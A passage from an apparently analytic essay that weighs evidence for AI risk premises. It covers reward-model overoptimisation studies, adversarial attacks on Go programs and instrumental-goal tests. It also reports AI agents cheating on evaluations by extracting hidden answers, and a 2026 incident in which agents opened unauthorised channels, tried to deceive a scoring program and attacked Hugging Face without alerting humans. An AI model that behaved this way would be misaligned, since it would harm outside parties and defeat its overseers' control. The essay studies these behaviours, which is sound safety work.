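Hägele and colleagues measured this share on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models had less error-incoherence on easy questions, but about the same amount or more on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, and found that bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. They took these results as a reason to expect that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will look more like accidents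 than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics objected to the word "incoherence". Most people would take it to mean that a model's behaviour makes less sense, but in the table, the model with the higher share is better by every other measure. A developer could reduce the small model's error-incoherence by further increasing its bias. The measure is also a poor guide to whether an agent has a steady goal. An archer who always aims at the bull's-eye, and whose arrows scatter evenly around it, has an error-incoherence of 100%.

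Difficulty could also explain the result about long reasoning, because models reason for longer about harder questions, and their answers to those questions may vary more for reasons unrelated to length. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing attempts at the same question, and found that error-incoherence was higher when the model happened to reason for longer than usual. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. Error-incoherence fell slightly when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, which also suggests that length itself isn't the main cause.

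The frontier models in these experiments date from 2025, and the results are a weak basis for predicting how systems that work on their own for many hours will fail. Over a long task, an agent can check its work and correct random slips, which reduces variance, or it can build on an early mistake, which increases variance. Which effect is larger may change between model generations.

### Preferences, behaviour and errors

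Consistent stated preferences, behaviour that follows them and repeatable errors can each occur without the others. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes consistently but didn't work harder for the ones they ranked highest. Stockfish reliably steers towards checkmate but can't state a preference. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has an error-incoherence of zero but has no preferences.

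Forecasts that a superintelligence will pursue a goal against opposition depend mainly on behaviour. A low rate of circular preferences makes such behaviour a little more plausible, because an agent with a stable ranking has something definite to pursue. High error-incoherence makes it less likely that an agent's failures will all push in one direction, but the agent could still be pursuing a fixed goal clumsily. More direct evidence would come from situations where agents have to act and where following a preference means giving up something else they have learned to value.

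## Experiments on trained agents under optimisation pressure

Researchers have also studied systems that have to earn a score, win a game or finish a task. These experiments test three more claims: that strong optimisation makes an imperfect measure unreliable, that people can't find serious errors in a superhuman system, and that training leads agents to pursue instrumental goals.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

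Later work on overoptimisation still starts from the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI studied how true quality changes as a language model is optimised harder against a learned reward model. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, in place of human judgements. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the large one scored its answers.

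Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. Two formulas fitted the true score, one for picking the best of n answers and one for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best of n,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α mainly sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how soon the reward model's errors stop that rise. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Picking the best of n candidates then raises quality until d reaches 2.5, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. The gain there is 1.25 standard deviations. With more candidates quality falls, and by the formula the gain returns to zero when the divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding multiple is about 7.4, whatever α and β are.

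Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in quality.

The larger language model did not exploit the reward model's errors noticeably sooner than the smaller one. True quality peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between measured and true scores was almost the same too. This is reassuring about whether greater capability makes overoptimisation worse, but two sizes of an old model are a weak basis for a forecast. The KL penalty that developers use as a safeguard did no better than stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

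### Whether the pattern holds for newer methods

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

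The closest recent update comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They asked how much true quality a developer can gain from M comparisons and a divergence of at most K. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

More optimisation can help while K is smaller than ln M. Once K exceeds ln M, the data can't support any further gain, and extra optimisation risks doing harm. The gain also grows very slowly with more data. If it is exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 41%, and doubling it from its level at 1,000 takes a trillion comparisons.

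To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and recorded the highest true score each one reached with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. A rival formula, in which the gain grows with ln M itself, did almost as well for the smallest reward model and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but both formulas imply slow growth.

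This partly answers the worry that developers can't know when to stop, because it ties the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. But the theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed, and the formula describes the peak but not how steeply quality falls beyond it. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers. They did not train a language model by reinforcement learning, which they left to future work. Developers can collect fresh feedback as they go, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model only slows overoptimisation and brings smaller gains each time.

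### When the measure accepts cheating

Developers now also train models against automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. These checks don't have the random errors of a learned reward model, but they can leave out something the developer wanted, such as solving the task honestly.

A result from June 2026 shows how large this gap can be. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed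 the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends mostly on how METR treats the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests.

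The measured score and the intended one clearly came apart here, but the evaluation can't tell us whether stronger optimisation caused this, because METR didn't compare versions of the model with more and less training. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

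METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI and METR to detect. It would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. The same problem arises here because detected misbehaviour is an imperfect measure of actual misbehaviour, and developers who train against it may reduce detections without making the model any more honest.

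### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures an opponent's connected group by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attack used a second program, the adversary, trained in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

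Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched version. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

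The ring attack works even when KataGo searches deeply. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

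This is a clear failure of a transfer premise. KataGo learned by self-play, and an idealised version of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo came close enough to the ideal to beat every human professional, but it didn't become hard to exploit. A likely reason is that a program playing itself only faces opponents that share its weaknesses.

### What the defences achieved

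KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One was an arms race in which attacker and defender took turns to train for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The table gives the win rates of newly trained adversaries when the defended program examined about 65,000 positions per move.

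| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI. The same adversary won 65% of games at about 4,000 positions per move. Another adversary beat this version in 91% of games at about 500 positions per move, using an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

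The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, an adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games when the defender searched about 500 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched about 4,000. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the defender's training compute. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap completely.

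All these win rates date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how the newest Go programs would fare. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tried a network that mixes both designs. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust but still vulnerable to ring positions. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still cited adversarial strategies as ways to exploit KataGo.

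### Whether KataGo is the kind of agent the claim describes

The Go experiments don't refute Yudkowsky's claim as he stated it, because the claim was about a system that can foresee and correct its own mistakes, and KataGo can't. Its weights stay fixed during play, and it has no information about how its opponents trained and no record of losing the previous thousand games in the same way. A general agent that kept losing to a weak player would presumably try to find out why.

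The KataGo results do refute a simpler inference, that a system far better than people overall makes no mistakes that people can foresee. An amateur who has heard of the ring attack can see that KataGo is about to lose to it. The same counterexample applies to any forecast based on capability alone, without an account of how the system finds and repairs its own errors.

Players had used KataGo for three years without exploiting its weakness to the ring attack, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Finding the attack took a specially trained program and about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. Yudkowsky's argument would predict that people without such help would miss the error. Their ability to find errors in a superintelligence might depend on having a copy to practise against and comparable computing power.

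Of these experiments, the nine-round arms race comes closest to a system that looks for its own weaknesses. The defender learned to beat almost every attack it had met, but new variations on the same attack still worked, even though humans find them no harder to handle. Searching for weaknesses and training against them therefore isn't always enough. A superintelligence might generalise better from its mistakes, and that ability would then protect it.

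### Whether reinforcement learning encourages instrumental goals

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) studies how training affects signs of instrumental goals. It tests 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, from different points in its training. The model was trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

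Each version responded to the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a test covering themes such as avoiding shutdown and deceiving overseers. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive.

| Stage of training | Positive responses |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
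| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a fall, but most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The versions on either side of step 200 scored 34.2% and 38.2%, so the peak may be partly chance. A simpler reading is that the rate stayed near 38% for a while and then dropped. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

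The size of the drop is uncertain. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average, but on only 55% at step 200. The average score fell less sharply than the share of positives, from 0.30 after imitation to 0.22 at the end. The paper gives two slightly different sets of p-values for this change, though all are below 0.05. The researchers also capped responses at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If later versions reasoned at greater length, some of the drop could come from responses that were cut off before reaching a decision.

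The wording of the prompts explains little of the pattern. Alparslan and colleagues labelled each prompt according to whether it used harmful language, appealed to a good cause or presented people as obstacles. Together these features explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and adjusting statistically for harmful wording did not change the overall drop.

These results count against the idea that any reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power. They are weaker evidence about the kind of training that the power-seeking theorems give us reason to worry about. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown doesn't help a model answer a mathematics question, so checkable rewards of this kind don't reinforce either behaviour. A stronger test would train a model on long projects where extra resources help, then examine its actions as well as what it writes.

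### How much of their ability models apply to a goal

Most forecasts also assume that an advanced AI will use everything it can do in pursuit of its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this separately from ability. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, a model that measured as carefully as it can would average 17 cm, and this one averages 16.5 cm. Its score is 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does its best.

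To estimate R*, the researchers tested each skill on its own. In the tower task, the models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was noisy. They took repeated measurements and did reasonably well when measuring a block was the whole task, but all of them took fewer when it was the first step towards building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

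Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, running each about 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still fell short of full goal-directedness.

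A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that aim instead of the one in the prompt. The models tested also date from early 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that newer models may do much more to get a high score. The measure wouldn't distinguish cheating from honest effort because it depends only on results, so a model that exploited a bug in the block world could score above 1.

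## Observations of people, animals, markets and deployed AI systems

Evolution and markets have shaped agents for much longer than machine learning has. If such pressure reliably produces consistent agents, animals and people should make consistent choices. But both often choose inconsistently, although some of their inconsistencies are useful and others disappear with experience.

### Preference reversals

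In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each was worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safe bet when they had to pick one, but asked for more money to give up the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students asked for more to give up the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

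These answers leave people open to a money pump. Suppose someone would buy or sell the long shot for $6 and the safe bet for $4. A trader can sell them the long shot for $6, take it back in exchange for the safe bet, which they prefer, and then buy the safe bet for $4. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so indifference to imaginary stakes doesn't explain them.

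In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a pump of this kind on people in a laboratory, and most of the reversals disappeared within a few rounds. This is about the most direct evidence there is for the pressure premise. But the experimenters had to supply the pressure, and the casino's customers had apparently never met anyone who exploited this mistake.

Circular preferences are harder to establish. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people gambles that ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Some people chose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the likelier prize between the two ends of the series. Tversky had picked these people because they showed signs of doing this. When Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed such data in 2011, they found that most of it also fitted preferences that were transitive at any one moment but varied over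 time. Researchers who look for circular preferences in language models' answers also struggle to separate them from noise.

### Inconsistent choices that pay

The biologist Thomas Waite offered gray jays raisins inside tubes, where a bird presumably feels less safe the further in it has to go. The jays preferred one raisin 28 cm inside to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm. But they didn't prefer one at 28 cm to three at 56 cm. Other experimenters have reported that adding a poor option changes how hummingbirds and honeybees choose between two better ones.

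Some of these violations may come from how experimenters describe the options. Suppose a bird needs four seeds to survive the night. One patch always provides three seeds, and another provides six half the time and none otherwise. A bird that hasn't eaten should choose the risky patch, because three seeds won't save it. If it has already eaten one seed, the safe patch guarantees survival, while the risky one still offers a 50% chance. The bird's preference between the patches reverses, although its goal is still to survive the night.

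Animals learn about the options in an experiment by trying them, so adding an option can change how much they have eaten and therefore what they choose. In 2004 Cynthia Schuck-Paim and two colleagues showed that adding a poor option altered starlings' choices when it also altered their hunger. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in hunger.

Shah pointed out that someone can always excuse an inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes. The explanation in the starling experiment is more convincing than such an excuse because it predicted when the inconsistency would go away.

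John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed in 2014 that an animal can have intransitive preferences even if it gets food as fast as possible. This can happen when the options in front of it indicate what it is likely to find soon. For example, it may be worth turning down a mediocre meal only when something better nearby is likely to become available again. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and a fixed ranking of foods is useful only where it does so. An observer who tested such an animal for a fixed ranking could therefore wrongly conclude that it forages poorly.

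### Traders and the endowment effect

The best evidence that ordinary experience removes an inconsistency comes from research on the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. Of those given a mug, 89% kept it, and of those given chocolate, 90% did. In a third group, who chose between the two, 56% took the mug.

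*Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) reports a similar experiment at a sports card show in Florida. List randomly gave each of 74 professional dealers and 74 other visitors one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia, a ticket stub or a certificate, and offered to exchange it for the other. The table gives the share who accepted.

| | Started with the ticket stub | Started with the certificate |
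|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 45.7% | 43.6% |
| Other visitors | 20.0% | 25.6% |

If ownership made no difference, the two shares in each row should add up to about 100%, because everyone who would swap the stub for the certificate would refuse the opposite swap. They add up to 46% for the other visitors and 89% for the dealers, which is statistically indistinguishable from 100%. The effect was also absent among visitors who traded at least six times a month, most of whom had been trading for years.

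People who don't get attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers, in which case trading wouldn't have changed them. List tested this and concluded that experience itself plays a significant part. A second paper, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011), gave people market experience as part of the experiment instead of relying on those who had sought it out, and found that the experience alone was enough to remove the anomaly.

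These traders learned while staying in the market. In Sandroni's theorem, traders who predict badly lose their money instead of learning. A developer could likewise train an AI agent further or replace it.

### Whether the lesson carries over

An advanced AI will face choices unlike any in its training, so it matters whether dealers who have learned to trade cards also become more consistent about other things. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, tested this with mugs and chocolate bars on more than 375 people at a similar market. Inexperienced people held on to whatever they had been given, while very experienced ones mostly traded as standard economic theory predicts, so their experience had carried over to goods they didn't deal in. In an earlier version of the paper, List found that experience had mainly changed how people sold, by making them more willing to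 part with what they owned.

*Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* distinguishes uncertainty about which item one would prefer from uncertainty about trading itself, such as whether the other person is trying to cheat. In its experiment, people had to give up what they had in a series of exchanges, and afterwards they no longer favoured whatever they owned. Experienced traders may therefore have lost only a general wariness of trading. That would affect their trades of mugs as much as their trades of baseball cards, but it would not affect, for example, their choices between lotteries.

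Studies of professionals in other markets give mixed results. List and Haigh (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, gave the Allais choices to students and to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. The traders violated the independence axiom less often than the students, but some still did.

In another test, reported in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List expected professional traders to show less myopic loss aversion than students, but found that they showed more. People with this bias may refuse a series of bets if they check the result after each one, even though they would accept the same series as a package. Suppose someone counts losses one and a half times as heavily as gains, and can take a bet that wins $250 a third of the time and loses $100 otherwise. One such bet is worth about −$17 to them, but three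 taken together are worth about +$6, because some of the wins and losses cancel before the person weighs them.

Dealers can also make mistakes in their own trade, even after years of competition. List reported in 2002 that professional card dealers sometimes valued a set of cards less when it came with extra cards in poor condition, although they could have thrown the extra cards away. Market pressure seems to correct mistakes that regularly lose traders money, and some closely related ones. That fits Grace's account of pressure better than it fits a general movement towards expected utility maximisation.

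### A survey of intelligence and coherence

People are the most intelligent agents we can observe, and their goals often conflict and change. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that this is part of a general pattern in which more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He tested this with the help of 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Nobody did both rankings or knew the hypothesis.

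Raters judging coherence were asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the work a pilot based on the subjective judgements of a small group of similar people. Anthropic says the 2026 experiments on error-incoherence were an attempt to replace these judgements with measurements.

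The main objection is that simple things seem more coherent because they are easier to describe. A thirsty rat in a box with a lever that releases water may learn to press the lever, while an oak tree in the same box won't. The rat pursues water in more circumstances, but the oak seems to have the more consistent goal because "it grows towards the light" covers most of what it does. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that by this standard a rock is extremely coherent, and so is a broken model that always gives the same answer. Sohl-Dickstein also raises the possibility that crows are as coherent as sea anemones but do more things we don't understand.

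The choice of organisations may also have skewed the result. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and those that are neither seldom come to mind. Cleverness and single-mindedness will then tend to be negatively correlated among the organisations people think of, even if they are unrelated among organisations in general.

Even if the pattern is real, less coherent agents can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with 100 units of ability that applies 80% of them coherently has an effective ability of 80, while one with 1,000 units that applies 20% has 200. People, for example, have far more influence over the world than any animal with simpler aims.

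The survey provides little evidence about the pressure premise, but one result suggests a way to test it. People ranked living creatures as much more coherent than AI models of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein thinks evolution may explain this, because extra intelligence persists only if the animal uses it to survive and reproduce. He proposes checking whether organisations that have lasted longer are more coherent than others of similar intelligence.

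### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of cybersecurity tasks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that several of the models had escaped OpenAI's control and attacked an outside company. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

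The trouble began with tasks that had no legitimate solution. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the way the instructions require, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the expected answer, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so they tried to find out how the program worked in order to deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answer they already had.

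An AI model classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest stage. Most agents gave several reasons. The table shows the most common ones, along with one unrelated to an agent's own task.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
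| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the classifying, had taken part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scoring program, and less at stealing answers.

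### The task score and the means to it

The agents' behaviour fits both a narrow pursuit of the task score and the pursuit of instrumental goals, because they sought information, access and computing resources that might help them get the score. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents with very different final goals would seek such things, but these agents were all trying to pass the same kind of test. The incident therefore shows that trained agents can seek power as a means to a goal, but not that most goals would lead them to do so.

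Some agents also did things that a narrow pursuit of their own score can't easily explain. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run for this purpose after reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero. This partly fits the theory of instrumental goals, because survival is useful to an agent only while it has something left to gain. The theory doesn't explain why the agent wanted to help the others. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which might be the reason.

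Many of the agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. They still got far into another company's systems, so an AI evidently doesn't need a precise plan or consistent goals to do serious damage.

Unlike the agents in the models that Thorstad criticised, these agents considered reasons against what they were doing. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulative. Most carried on, and one reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered doing so. This supports the reply that an agent can understand a moral reason without being motivated by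 it.

### What an incident can't show without uneventful runs

It is hard to say how likely an agent was to behave like this, partly because the exact number of agents OpenAI launched isn't public. If it launched 20,000, 3.5% of them joined the attack, and if it launched 70,000, 1% did. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Someone who wants to run a single isolated agent might find the low figures reassuring, but anyone who lets many agents communicate should worry about the 90% figure.

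The 700 decisions were not independent, because hundreds of agents switched to the attack after one of them reported a breakthrough. For some purposes, the incident is therefore closer to one event than to 700. To estimate how often such events happen, we would need to know how many similar tests ran without one.

We would also need separate counts for different conditions. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and gave 7,000 of them impossible tasks. If 1,000 of the 1,200 agents on the message board came from that group, then 14% of agents with impossible tasks used the board, compared with 1.5% of the rest. If only 420 came from that group, the rate was 6% in both groups and the impossible tasks made no difference. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, and their report doesn't include these counts. OpenAI researchers did tell them that these models had been setting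 up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggests that this part of the behaviour wasn't an isolated incident.

The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, which is what the pressure premise is about. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If earlier versions of the same model attempted the same tasks, with the same chance to communicate, and never attacked anyone, the cause would probably lie in a later stage of training.
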